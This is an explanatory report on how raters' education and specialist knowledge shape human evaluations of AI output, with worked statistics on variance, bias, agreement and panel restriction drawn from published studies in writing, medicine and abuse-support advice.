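Education can explain a low percentage of the variance even if graduates and other raters prefer different texts. Hu and Collier's method assumes that a trait raises or lowers a person's scores by the same amount for every text. Suppose graduates give text A a 4 and text B a 3, while an equal number of other raters do the reverse. Both groups average 3.5, so education explains 0% of the variance in this model, even though they disagree about which text is better.

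A difference in severity can cause problems even when it explains a low percentage of the variance in scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, the 0.14-point gap in politeness ratings explains only about 0.4% of their variance in a panel with equal numbers of graduates and others. But replacing that panel with one of graduates only would lower the average by 0.07 points, however many people took part. The shift would mislead a developer who compared this year's score from graduates with last year's from a mixed panel.

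## How do specialists' ratings differ from those of other educated raters?

People with degrees do not necessarily know the subject of the AI output they are rating. A lawyer with two degrees may know less about asthma than someone who left school at 16 and has an asthmatic child. Comparing specialists with other educated raters can show how subject knowledge affects ratings when general education is roughly equal.

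In most such comparisons, specialists find more fault with AI output. They also disagree with one another, sometimes about what a good answer is.

### Two groups of educated readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared specialists' ratings of creative writing with those of other educated raters. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the writers, with 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. The researchers paired each of the 150 human excerpts with an AI excerpt.

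The same 28 writers then judged the pairs, though never their own work. On Prolific, 516 general readers also judged them, all from the United States or Britain, with a college degree and a perfect approval record. Neither group knew the source of each excerpt. They chose which excerpt was better written and which came closer to the original author's style. For the style question, readers also saw a passage by that author. Readers had to explain each choice in two or three sentences.

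In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table gives the odds ratios and the share of comparisons that the AI excerpt won.

| Condition and question | MFA readers | General readers with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompting, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
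| Fine-tuning, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuning, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

An odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI excerpts, and one below 1 means they favoured the human ones. These ratios look more extreme than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI excerpt in 80% of comparisons, the odds of choosing it are 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The odds ratio is then 4 / 0.25, or 16, although readers choose the AI excerpts only four times as often as the human ones.

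The paper reports the percentages for fine-tuning, and the same calculation gives those for prompting. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that MFA readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. They chose the human excerpts only two to three times as often as the AI ones, although the paper calls their preferences "six- to eight-fold".

In the prompting condition, MFA readers agreed with each other about quality more than general readers did (kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08). Two MFA readers picked the same excerpt in roughly three out of four pairs, while two general readers did so in about 55%, barely more than chance. General readers as a group still had a real preference for AI writing, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.53 to 2.15. Thousands of judgements can reveal a slight preference even when individual readers often disagree.

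The general readers were native English speakers with degrees and perfect records, but they still preferred the writing that the specialists rejected. This shows that a typical screen does not select people who judge as specialists do. The study can't estimate the effect of a degree, because it included no readers without one.

Training in writing may explain only part of the difference. MFA readers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the MFA readers had more reason to read closely. They also judged work by people from similar programmes, whose taste they may share.

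### Why fine-tuning changed the specialists' verdict

After fine-tuning, the MFA readers preferred the AI excerpts on both questions. The general readers did so by a wider margin, and the difference between the groups remained statistically significant. Besides the training, the two conditions differed in that the second covered fewer authors, used only GPT-4o, and included a single AI excerpt for each author.

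The MFA readers' kappa for quality rose to 0.67. They usually agreed on which excerpt was better, although their overall preference between AI and human excerpts was now fairly even. General readers' kappa was still only 0.12.

Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the more strongly Pangram identified a text as AI-written, the less likely MFA readers were to choose it, but general readers were no less likely to choose such texts. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between detection scores and MFA readers' choices.

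The MFA readers may have disliked the habits of AI prose because those habits make writing worse. Or they may have recognised the excerpts as AI-written and rated them lower for that reason, as readers in other experiments did when they saw an AI label. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs of AI writing, so the reversal fits both explanations. Readers' guesses about the source of each excerpt would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

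Which group's ratings are more valid depends on the purpose. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI writing could compete with authors for sales, and they regard the general readers as closer to the people who buy books. An editor at a literary magazine would find the MFA readers' judgement more useful. The AI models date from 2024, so the win rates from either group are weak evidence about current systems.

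### Specialists and patients on medical answers

Medical answers contain facts that a specialist is more likely to know than another educated person. In Shekar and colleagues' study, for example, lay participants accepted most of the AI answers that physicians had graded as inaccurate, but the study did not compare people with the same level of education.

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to doing so. The study used 263 questions from a Chinese book for people with inflammatory bowel disease, a chronic illness of the gut. It compared the book's answers, most of which came from specialist doctors, with GPT-3.5 answers collected in 2023. The raters were three physicians who treat the disease and three patients who have it, each with at least an undergraduate education. They saw both answers without being told the source.

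The physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete, and neither saw a difference in overall quality. Yan and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked the knowledge to spot ChatGPT's errors.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The statistical tests account for variation between questions but not between people, so their results apply to these six raters rather than to physicians and patients in general. The researchers dismissed a result with a p-value of .03 because they had run many tests, and the same reasoning would rule out the physicians' preference on accuracy, which had a p-value of .02. The three physicians were co-authors of the paper, and the book came partly from a hospital centre where some of the researchers work. The researchers excluded patients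 who had read the book but do not mention doing the same for physicians.

The result for empathy is unclear. According to the paper, patients found the doctors' answers more empathetic and physicians saw no difference. Yet the average rating over all raters was higher for ChatGPT (4.06) than for the doctors (3.99).

### Lung specialists and general paediatricians

The raters in a larger study had nearly the same level of education, because they were all doctors. Çağlar, Özdemir Kaçer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, asked ChatGPT ten common questions about children's coughs. In Türkiye, 32 general paediatricians and 32 paediatric lung specialists rated the answers from 1 to 10.

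The specialists trusted the answers less (median 6.00 against 7.15) and considered them more dangerous (4.85 against 3.30). The doctors also said whether anything was wrong with each answer. The table shows results for four of the ten questions, with the general paediatricians' figure first in each cell.

| Question | Median trust | Median danger | Doctors who found something wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
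| When does a child need antibiotics for a cough? | 8 / 8 | 3 / 3.5 | 4 / 9 |
| When should you worry about a child's cough? | 7 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 1 / 10 |
| How do you stop a child from coughing at night? | 5 / 2.5 | 4 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| What is the best treatment for a child's cough? | 8 / 6 | 2.5 / 4.5 | 6 / 13 |

Over all ten questions, specialists reported a problem in 31% of their judgements and general paediatricians in 11%. The gap was close to zero for the question about antibiotics and large for the one about coughing at night. Harsher rating alone should produce a similar gap on every question, so something in particular answers must have bothered the specialists more than it bothered the general paediatricians.

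But the specialists did not agree on where the problems were. Only 13 of the 32 objected to the most criticised answer, which was on the best treatment. Only eight said anything was wrong with the answer on night coughs, even though its median danger score was 8, possibly because an answer can be dangerous for what it omits. The specialists gave the night-cough answer a median of 2 for comprehensiveness, while the general paediatricians gave it 5.

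The researchers did not ask the doctors to describe the problems, so nobody can check who was right. They used the doctors' judgement as the reference standard and the specialists as the benchmark, but acknowledged that some disagreement may reflect real clinical controversy. The doctors also knew that ChatGPT had written the answers, so part of the gap could come from specialists disliking AI advice in their own field.

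### Advice for people whose partners spy on them

Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, trackers, shared accounts and other technology to monitor, harass or control someone. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied the answers that survivors' questions received from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for such questions, Ruth and Aimee.

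Two experts on the research team judged 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, using about three authoritative sources per question. They found 86% of the answers imperfect in at least one respect. In a trial on 30 answers, they agreed well, with kappas of 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety.

Some of the faults were bad advice. In 21 cases, for instance, a chatbot recommended a VPN for dealing with spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment. A VPN hides a user's internet address, which does not help with these problems. More often, the experts objected to omissions. In 49 cases, a chatbot did not mention that some spyware can survive a factory reset, and in 80 cases, it did not warn that changing a device or account could make the abuser more aggressive.

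The researchers also recruited 114 survivors through Prolific to rate how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Most felt at least somewhat confident, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the answers the experts considered perfect and the rest. Survivors gave their highest average confidence rating to Aimee, which had the largest share of answers the experts judged unsafe (74%). GPT-4o had the smallest share (54%), although the experts judged it on more questions.

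The survivors' ratings did not track the experts', but this is a weak test of whether survivors can recognise bad advice. Only 22 of the answers they rated were perfect by the experts' standard, too few to detect a modest difference. The two groups also answered different questions. Survivors never rated accuracy or safety, and advice that they correctly rate as easy to follow can still harm them. A developer might mistake high confidence ratings for evidence that the advice is good.

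Without prompting, survivors raised the fear of escalation, one of the experts' main concerns, 72 times in their comments. One pointed out that leaving a phone plan that a spouse pays for could start an argument about the reason. The researchers, none of whom had experienced such abuse, said they lacked survivors' kind of domain expertise, and they left it to survivors to judge whether people could act on the advice.

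Part of the experts' advantage may also come from their method, since they looked up the facts before rating. A careful graduate with the same sources and enough time might have caught some of the same errors, but the study had no group of graduates who worked this way.

### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether specialists share one standard, in which case a researcher could hire any of them and get much the same ratings. Three psychiatrists who had trained in the United States rated 360 replies by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health problems. They used a detailed 5-point rubric with eight items, after practising with it together for 90 minutes.

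Agreement was still poor, with the intraclass correlation for a single rater between 0.09 and 0.30 on every item, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists' average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. The most lenient psychiatrist scored higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%, so the 0.55-point gap between them was a consistent difference rather than random error.

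These psychiatrists disagreed about what the items meant as well as how severely to score them, so their ratings are harder to correct than if they differed only by a constant amount. One item asked whether a reply made the limits of an AI system clear. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 on this item because those replies did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Their average scores were 2.13 and 3.82. Adding 1.69 points to the strictest psychiatrist's scores would make the averages equal, but those scores would still barely distinguish one reply from another.

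In interviews after the ratings, the first psychiatrist put avoiding harm above everything else. The second, who remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response", cared most about whether a reply would encourage the person to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies and that more calibration would not remove it. The ratings for the limits of AI support this well, but the evidence from other items is weaker. Three raters are too few to distinguish a school of thought from an individual habit, and people can construct a coherent philosophy afterwards to explain their scores. The intraclass correlation is also low when the texts hardly differ in quality, even if raters' scores are fairly close. Averaged over all items,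 the psychiatrists' scores were typically about half a point from their joint mean.

The scores for potential harm are hard to interpret. The paper says that the strictest psychiatrist also saw the most potential harm, with averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, but it also says that 5 is the best score on every item. If a 5 on these items means the least harm, this psychiatrist considered the replies almost harmless, and the dispute was mainly about what else a good reply should contain.

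Disagreement was greatest for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and smallest for replies about ADHD. The difference in disagreement between the suicide and ADHD replies was only 0.14 points, but it was statistically significant. If a developer averages the three psychiatrists' scores on a reply about suicide, the result may be a score that none of them would endorse.

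### Knowing the field and knowing the question

Specialists also differ in how well they know the topic they are judging. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings of long research reports with citations, written by AI systems. The study hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. In the "near" condition, the experts chose questions in or close to their own field. In the "deep" condition, they wrote questions on topics they knew very well, often from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them.

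Based on overall scores, the experts and a language model acting as a judge preferred the same report in 66.7% of pairs in the near condition and 58.7% in the deep condition. Their agreement on whether the passages were relevant to the question was higher in the deep condition (54.7%) than in the near condition (43.3%).

Hwang and colleagues infer that the model's judgments are closer to those of a general researcher than to those of someone with deep knowledge of the topic. The samples are too small to establish this. With 60 pairs in one condition and 75 in the other, a gap of eight points is about one standard error. The conditions also differed in other ways, since one expert took part only in the deep condition and one of the AI systems was not the same in both. Agreement with a language model also cannot show which experts were right.

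In a follow-up, the experts reviewed cases in which the model had disagreed with them about relevance. Near experts and deep experts insisted on their own answer about equally often. When they didn't insist, near experts were more likely to accept that the model was right, while deep experts tended to say that both answers were defensible. Knowing a topic well seems to make people less willing to defer, but it doesn't always make them think there is one correct answer.

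Earlier in the study, pairs of experts ranked reports on randomly assigned questions and agreed only 55% of the time. That figure counts cases where only one expert declared a tie as disagreements. With half credit for those cases, agreement was 82.9%, so the experts seldom preferred opposite reports. Still, one expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether sources supported the claims.

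Hwang and colleagues recommend matching raters' expertise to the purpose of the evaluation. Deep experts suit a study that checks whether a report's details are right. Near experts may be better for predicting what a general user would think, since deep experts notice things that such users don't.

### Hidden faults and disputed standards

Specialists agree most about features they can point to in the text. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. People wrote the messages, but studies of chatbots rate similar qualities. The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.77 for the amount of practical advice and 0.76 for attempts to explore the other person's experiences. It was only 0.29 for whether a message communicated an understanding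 of those experiences.

How much experts agreed with one another on a quality was only weakly related to how much they agreed with crowdworkers (a correlation of 0.17 across the 21 qualities). Even a quality that experts rate consistently may therefore still need experts to rate it.

The two clinical raters in Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support showed a similar pattern. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.80 for comforting and 0.69 for offering another interpretation of events, but only 0.40 for endorsing the user's account. Lay raters can both under-report and over-report these behaviors. Lay majorities detected another interpretation in 67% of the cases where both clinical raters saw one, and reported comforting in 41% of the cases where both saw none.

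For endorsement, the average lay rating agreed with the average clinical rating about as well (0.41) as the two clinical raters agreed with each other. Averaging raises this figure by cancelling out some individual error. Still, some of the endorsement that lay raters missed may have been borderline rather than something any trained person would recognize.

The case for specialists is strongest when an output can be wrong in a way that only someone who knows the subject would suspect, as in medical or security advice. A careful graduate can look up a doubtful claim, but has nothing to look up when an answer omits something. For example, a rater has to know already that a factory reset may not remove spyware to notice that an answer leaves out this warning. Similarly, patients can see that one answer covers more points than another without knowing which important point both omit. A specialist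 rating a research report may also know that a cited paper does not support the claim.

Specialists are less dependable as a single standard when the question is how an AI system should behave. The psychiatrists disagreed about how explicitly a chatbot should state its limits, and the researchers disagreed about how much good citations should count. Hiring better-qualified raters can't settle such questions, so a study has to say whose standard it is using. If all the raters come from one school of thought, they could agree with each other and the results wouldn't show the dispute. For instance, the MFA readers' high kappa may reflect shared training as well as better judgment, so it doesn't prove their ratings are more valid.

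Many outputs raise both kinds of question. In a reply to someone with suicidal thoughts, one specialist can check whether a crisis number works, which is a matter of fact. But competent psychiatrists may differ on how firmly the reply should urge the person to call, so a single score for the whole reply would mix errors with differences of opinion.

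## What does restricting raters do to variance, agreement and error?

Researchers may prefer graduates even where subject knowledge doesn't matter, hoping that their scores will vary less. We can calculate when restricting raters to graduates would reduce variance, and what the drawbacks would be.

### Variance within and between groups

The variance of the scores for one text is the average variance within the education groups, weighted by group size, plus the variance between the groups' means. A panel of only graduates has no between-group variance, so its total variance is the variance among graduates.

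Suppose 40% of a chatbot's users are graduates, who would give a certain text 3.4 out of 5 on average. The other 60% would give it 3.8. Scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 in both groups, so the within-group variance is 1.0. The average over all users is 3.64, which is 0.24 above the graduates' mean and 0.16 below the other group's. The variance between the groups is therefore

0.4 × 0.24² + 0.6 × 0.16² = 0.038

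and the total is 1.038. Admitting only graduates lowers the variance from 1.038 to 1.0, or by less than 4%, but it moves the mean from 3.64 to 3.40. The scores scatter almost as much as before, around a different number.

Removing the between-group variance could cut the total by a fifth only if the two group means were about one standard deviation apart. Real gaps seem to be much smaller. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran Pei and Jurgens's analysis of offensiveness ratings with a separate baseline for each rater. Raters with a high school education scored the comments 0.02 points higher than college graduates, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.18. Even a gap of 0.18 points would add less than 0.01 to the variance.

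Raters with the same education differ from each other much more than the education groups do. When Maurer and colleagues added a personal baseline for each rater, the standard error of the gap between raters with graduate and college degrees rose from 0.027 to 0.095. That increase implies that lasting differences between raters make up about a quarter of the variation that the comments don't explain. Restricting raters by education leaves most of those differences in place.

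Restricting raters to graduates can therefore reduce variance substantially only if graduates' scores are less spread out than other people's. Suppose the means stay the same, but the standard deviation is 0.8 among graduates and 1.1 among everyone else. The average within-group variance is 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 1.21 = 0.982, and the total variance is 1.020. Admitting only graduates lowers the total to 0.64, a fall of 37%.

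### Are educated people more alike?

Psychologists have studied this question mostly with students, whom they often recruit because students are easy to find and supposedly alike. In *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?*, Hanel and Vione (2016) compared 6,352 students with 78,385 other people in 59 countries on five personality traits and seven sets of attitudes, such as trust in strangers. They expected students to vary less, but found no significant difference in spread within countries on any of the twelve measures.

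Reading skill gives a different result. *How representative are student convenience samples?* (Wild, Kyröläinen and Kuperman, 2022) found that students' scores on an international test of adult literacy were less spread out than the general population's in 31 of 32 countries, all except Kazakhstan. In the United States, the standard deviation was 39.6 for students and 46.4 for the general population, so the students' variance was 27% lower. Part of this difference comes from age, because the students were all between 16 and 25. Their variance was only 13% lower than that of Americans of the same age who weren't studying.

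Restricting raters by education narrows the range of literacy more than the range of attitudes, which makes sense because schools select for literacy and teach it. Ratings of AI output probably draw on both. Finding a false claim in a summary takes reading skill, while severity and a taste for warm or formal prose are more like attitudes. A restriction may therefore narrow the spread of error counts more than the spread of overall scores, but this is a guess, since neither study measured ratings.

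### Six raters or seven

If all users are the target population, the graduates' lower mean is a bias of −0.24. Mean squared error combines this bias with random variation. It is the variance of a single score divided by the number of raters, n, plus the square of the bias:

- Graduates only: 0.64/n + 0.24²
- All users: 1.020/n

| Raters per text | Error, graduates only | Error, all users |
|---|---|---|
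| 1 | 0.698 | 1.020 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.340 |
| 6 | 0.164 | 0.170 |
| 7 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 0.090 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.010 |

With up to six raters, a panel of graduates has a smaller error than a panel drawn from all users, because the graduates' lower variance outweighs their bias. With seven or more, the panel drawn from all users is more accurate. A panel of 100 graduates has a larger error than a panel of 20 people drawn from all users.

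The standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.1 in this example favor the restriction. If other users' scores instead have a standard deviation of 1.0, and graduates' scores are narrower in the same proportion as American students' literacy scores, graduates have the lower error only with three or fewer raters. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1.0, as in the original example, the full panel is more accurate even with one rater. When the groups are equally spread out, a graduate panel is more accurate only if the number of raters is smaller than the ratio of graduates to other users. With three raters per text, more than three-quarters of users would have to be graduates.

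Evaluations often collect only three to five ratings per item, as Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. With so few ratings, restricting raters could reduce the error in a single text's score. But most studies report a system's average over many texts. The median human evaluation covers 100 texts, according to a survey that Gehrmann and colleagues cite. If a different three people rate each of 100 texts, the average rests on 300 raters. If the gap between the groups is also the same for every text, the average's typical error from the choice of raters is about 0.24 points with graduates and 0.06 with the full panel.

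The calculation changes if the same three people rate all 100 texts. Their personal severity doesn't average out over texts, so the study is closer to having three raters than 300, and restricting who can rate might help. Pandita and colleagues ran simulations based on toxicity ratings in which the same people had judged batches of 20 comments. Using accuracy to detect that one model was worse than another took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored who had rated what, but 2,500 when it accounted for the raters in each batch.

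Researchers often choose the size of a panel by its standard error alone, which doesn't account for bias. In *SHOE* (2026), a paper on scoring how well AI systems recognise what people are doing with objects, five people rated each of 500 pairs for similarity on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers calculated a standard error of 0.34 and concluded that five raters were enough. If those raters also differed from the target population by 0.24 points, the typical error would be 0.42.

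Stable results don't rule out bias either. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared speech systems for Indian languages and found that the ranking became stable with 100 to 200 raters, meaning that a sample of that size gave the same order as the whole panel. A panel of graduates could pass the same test and still produce a ranking that most users would reject.

### Comparing two systems

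Many studies only need to know which of two systems is better. If the same rater scores an output from each, subtracting one score from the other removes the rater's severity, s. The difference contains only the intended quality, the shared bias and the remaining error of the two outputs:

X_A − X_B = (q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B) + (e_A − e_B)

A constant difference in severity between graduates and other users cancels in the same way. The table extends the example to two systems and gives two versions of it. In the first, graduates score both systems 0.4 points lower than other users do. In the second, the groups prefer different systems.

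| Raters | System A | System B, same preference | System B, different preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates (40%) | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Other users (60%) | 3.80 | 3.50 | 4.10 |
| All users | 3.64 | 3.34 | 3.70 |

When the groups differ only in severity, system A leads by 0.3 points whichever panel the researchers use. When the groups' preferences differ, graduates still put A ahead by 0.3, but B leads by 0.06 among all users, so a graduate panel would pick the wrong system for users as a whole.

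The level of the scores does matter if a developer uses a cutoff. If a system needs an average of 3.5 for release, system A passes when all users rate it but fails when only graduates do.

Having each rater score both systems also reduces variance, without excluding anyone. If the standard deviation is 0.6 for severity and 0.8 for the remaining error, the difference between two scores has a variance of 2.0 when they come from different raters and 1.28, or 36% less, when they come from the same rater. That is about as large a reduction as the restriction achieved in the generous example. The two reductions may not be additive. If graduates' scores vary less because graduates are similar in severity, the paired design has already removed that source of variance.

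A rater's severity cancels completely in a comparison of two systems only if it is the same for every text, and it may not be. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, found that the models' severity varied with essay quality. A rater who is strict only with good texts makes the better system's lead look smaller. If that habit is more common in one education group, the groups' ratings will show different gaps between the systems.

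Education can also affect how raters react to particular features of a text. In social media comments rated for hate speech, Maurer and colleagues found that the link between a comment's score and its number of hedges (words that express uncertainty) depended on the rater's education. They explored hundreds of possible effects, so this one needs confirmation. But if education affected reactions to hedging in AI output in the same way, a paired comparison of a cautious system and a confident one would not cancel out education's effect.

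### Higher agreement, lower validity

Restricting raters can increase agreement and still make the scores worse, because bias that raters share also raises the intraclass correlation. Researchers who judge a restriction by whether it raises agreement may therefore mistake shared bias for an improvement.

Suppose a study of correctness has the same variances as the earlier example of a confident tone, with 0.25 for quality and 1.0 for severity and error combined. This time the texts differ in formality, which is unrelated to their correctness. Raters who like formality add a bias with a variance of 0.25 to their scores, and other raters ignore formality. The table compares a panel that is 40% graduates with one that is all graduates. The last column shows how closely the average score of a very large panel would track correctness.

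| Who likes formality | Panel | Intraclass correlation | Correlation of the average with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | Everyone | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Graduates | Graduates only | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Other raters | Everyone | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Other raters | Graduates only | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If only graduates or only the other raters like formality, a researcher who chose the panel with higher agreement would choose the less valid one. When graduates like it, restricting the panel to graduates raises agreement but lowers validity, because the raters now agree about formality as well as correctness. The same restriction removes the bias when it comes from the other raters, but agreement falls.

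Raters can also agree because they have misunderstood the task in the same way. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) review 132 publications on the quality of human labels and ratings and warn that raters may share a flawed assumption or interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way. Graduates with similar schooling might be especially prone to this, although the review doesn't test that.

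*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tested language models as raters. Most gave very consistent answers across the different symptoms of depression, but this consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well they identified people who reported depression. A halo effect can make answers consistent even when the overall impression is wrong. How well a model identified these people correlated much more strongly (0.71) with how well its ratings held up when the researchers reworded the questions. Human raters may differ, but the result suggests checking whether scores hold up when the form changes, as well as whether raters agree on one version of it.

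Reliability coefficients are lower when the rated texts are alike, as *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* also notes, so researchers can't use them to compare panels that rated different texts. If graduates rate very good and very bad answers while a panel of mixed education rates answers of similar quality, the graduates will have a higher coefficient even if both panels are equally consistent.

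Measured agreement also depends on the choice of coefficient. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.52 for one expert's quality scores and 0.77 for the average of three. As in Huang and colleagues' study of product ideas, the result also depends on whether the coefficient counts differences in raters' severity as error. If the only effect of restricting raters to graduates were to make their severity more similar, the coefficient that counts these differences would rise and the other would not change. That increase would not help rank systems when the same people rate all of them.

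Researchers can test whether graduates rate more alike than non-graduates by having both groups rate the same texts. *GRASP* (2023) proposes dividing the agreement within a group by its agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with other people. The paper applies this ratio to safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 104 people, but does not test education. Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference. White women had a ratio of 0.75, so they agreed less with one another (0.114) than with everyone else (0.152). That result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but it illustrates that people who share a background don't necessarily rate alike.

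### What a graduate panel can't reveal

A restricted panel also makes it hard to learn whether the restriction was needed. Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when a sample covers only part of a variable's range. In the original example, the gap is 0.4 points and the standard deviations are 1.0. When 40% of raters are graduates, the correlation between having a degree and the score is −0.19. When 95% are graduates, the same gap gives a correlation of only −0.09. With one score per rater, an 80% chance of detecting the gap would take about 210 raters in the mixed panel and about 1,040 in the mostly graduate one. If everyone has a degree, the correlation can't be calculated, because there is nobody to compare the graduates with.

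University admissions have the same problem, because a university knows how well its admitted students did but not how the rejected applicants would have done. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it predicts results among the people who passed. Researchers would make the equivalent mistake if they concluded that education doesn't matter because a rating study found no difference between bachelor's and master's graduates.

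*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes direct restriction, which selects people on the variable of interest, such as education, from indirect restriction, which selects them on a related variable. For example, a reading test would remove many of the less educated people who read poorly, and the less educated people who passed might rate much as graduates do. Education would then seem unimportant, although it could matter a lot among unscreened people.

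Statisticians can sometimes correct for range restriction, usually by comparing the variable's standard deviation in the sample with its standard deviation in the whole population. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, researchers should double the correlation if the sample has half the population's standard deviation, which is roughly right for weak correlations. Rating platforms record their members' education, so researchers could often find the figures they need.

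But the correction assumes that the linear relationship in the sample also holds outside it. The British surveys that Sturgis and Brunton-Smith analysed give a reason to doubt this, because careless answering rose most steeply among people who had left school early. A trend among people with bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees could miss that rise entirely, so finding out how people without degrees rate requires ratings from them.

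### If the target is correctness

The comparison of six and seven raters treated the average user's score as the truth. In a study of correctness, the truth is the score that the facts support, so the full panel can be biased as well as the restricted one. Each panel's error is its variance plus the square of its distance from that score. The share of users with a degree doesn't matter here, because the study isn't meant to represent users.

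If graduates give a text a lower score because they noticed a false claim that other raters missed, restricting the panel to graduates moves the average score closer to the truth. If graduates' scores are also less spread out than other people's, a graduate panel is more accurate at every size. If their scores are more spread out, a very small panel may still be more accurate when it is open to everyone, but a large one will not.

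Graduates might instead give the lower score because they dislike the text's plain style. If the text is accurate, the restriction moves the average away from the truth. Lower variance could still offset this bias in a small panel, as it did when all users were the target, but not in a large one.

Alternatively, both groups may miss the false claim and overrate the text equally. Their bias is then the same, and the panels can differ only in variance. If graduates' ratings vary less, a single graduate's rating is slightly more accurate on average, but a large panel of either kind will average nearly the same wrong score.

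Researchers can't tell which of these cases applies from the spread of the scores or the agreement between raters. They need texts whose errors they already know, such as the answers in which Wu and Aji planted mistakes. If graduates and non-graduates rate those texts under the same conditions and for the same pay, researchers can see which group's scores fall more when a text contains an error.

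## Do other screens work better than education?

A degree is only indirect evidence that someone will read carefully or notice a false claim. Other screens use more direct evidence, such as how long a rater takes or whether they find an error the researchers know about. The case is strongest for testing raters on the task itself, while researchers learn little from a high approval rate. But a screen can make raters agree more without making them more accurate, and some screens remove people whose opinions the study needs.

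### What random answers do to a comparison

Suppose careful raters give system A an average of 4.0 on a 5-point scale and system B an average of 3.5. If 20% of the panel pick scores at random, those raters will average 3 for both systems. The averages for the whole panel are then

- System A: 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8
- System B: 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.4

The difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4. Random scores are also more spread out than careful ones. If careful scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and different people rate each system, the study needs about twice as many raters to detect the difference just as reliably.

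Screening can also exclude careful raters. Losing ten of them out of 100 does little harm if they are a random ten, but if they share a background or a taste, the study loses that group's judgement. The table shows what each common screen can remove and which careful raters it may exclude by mistake. The last column is mostly inferred from how the screens work.

| Screen | Error it can remove | Careful raters it may exclude |
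|---|---|---|
| Past approval rate | Work so poor that earlier researchers rejected it | Newcomers, and people whose work a researcher rejected unfairly |
| The platform's own vetting | Fake accounts and people with a record of poor answers | People who lack the right documents or want privacy |
| Attention check | Clicking without reading | People who slip once or misread a trick question |
| Completion time | Scoring faster than anyone could read | Fast readers and people who know the subject |
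| Repeated identical answers | Giving everything the same score | People who think the outputs are equally good |
| Test on the task itself | Misunderstanding the criteria or missing known errors | People with a defensible view that differs from the answer key |
| Agreement with other raters | Random answers and misread instructions | Sincere minorities, and people who notice an error that others miss |

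### Approval rates and reading time

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) tested several of these screens. Its AI stories came from GPT-2, which often drifted from the prompt and wrote far worse than current models, so the experiment is now mainly of interest for what it showed about raters.

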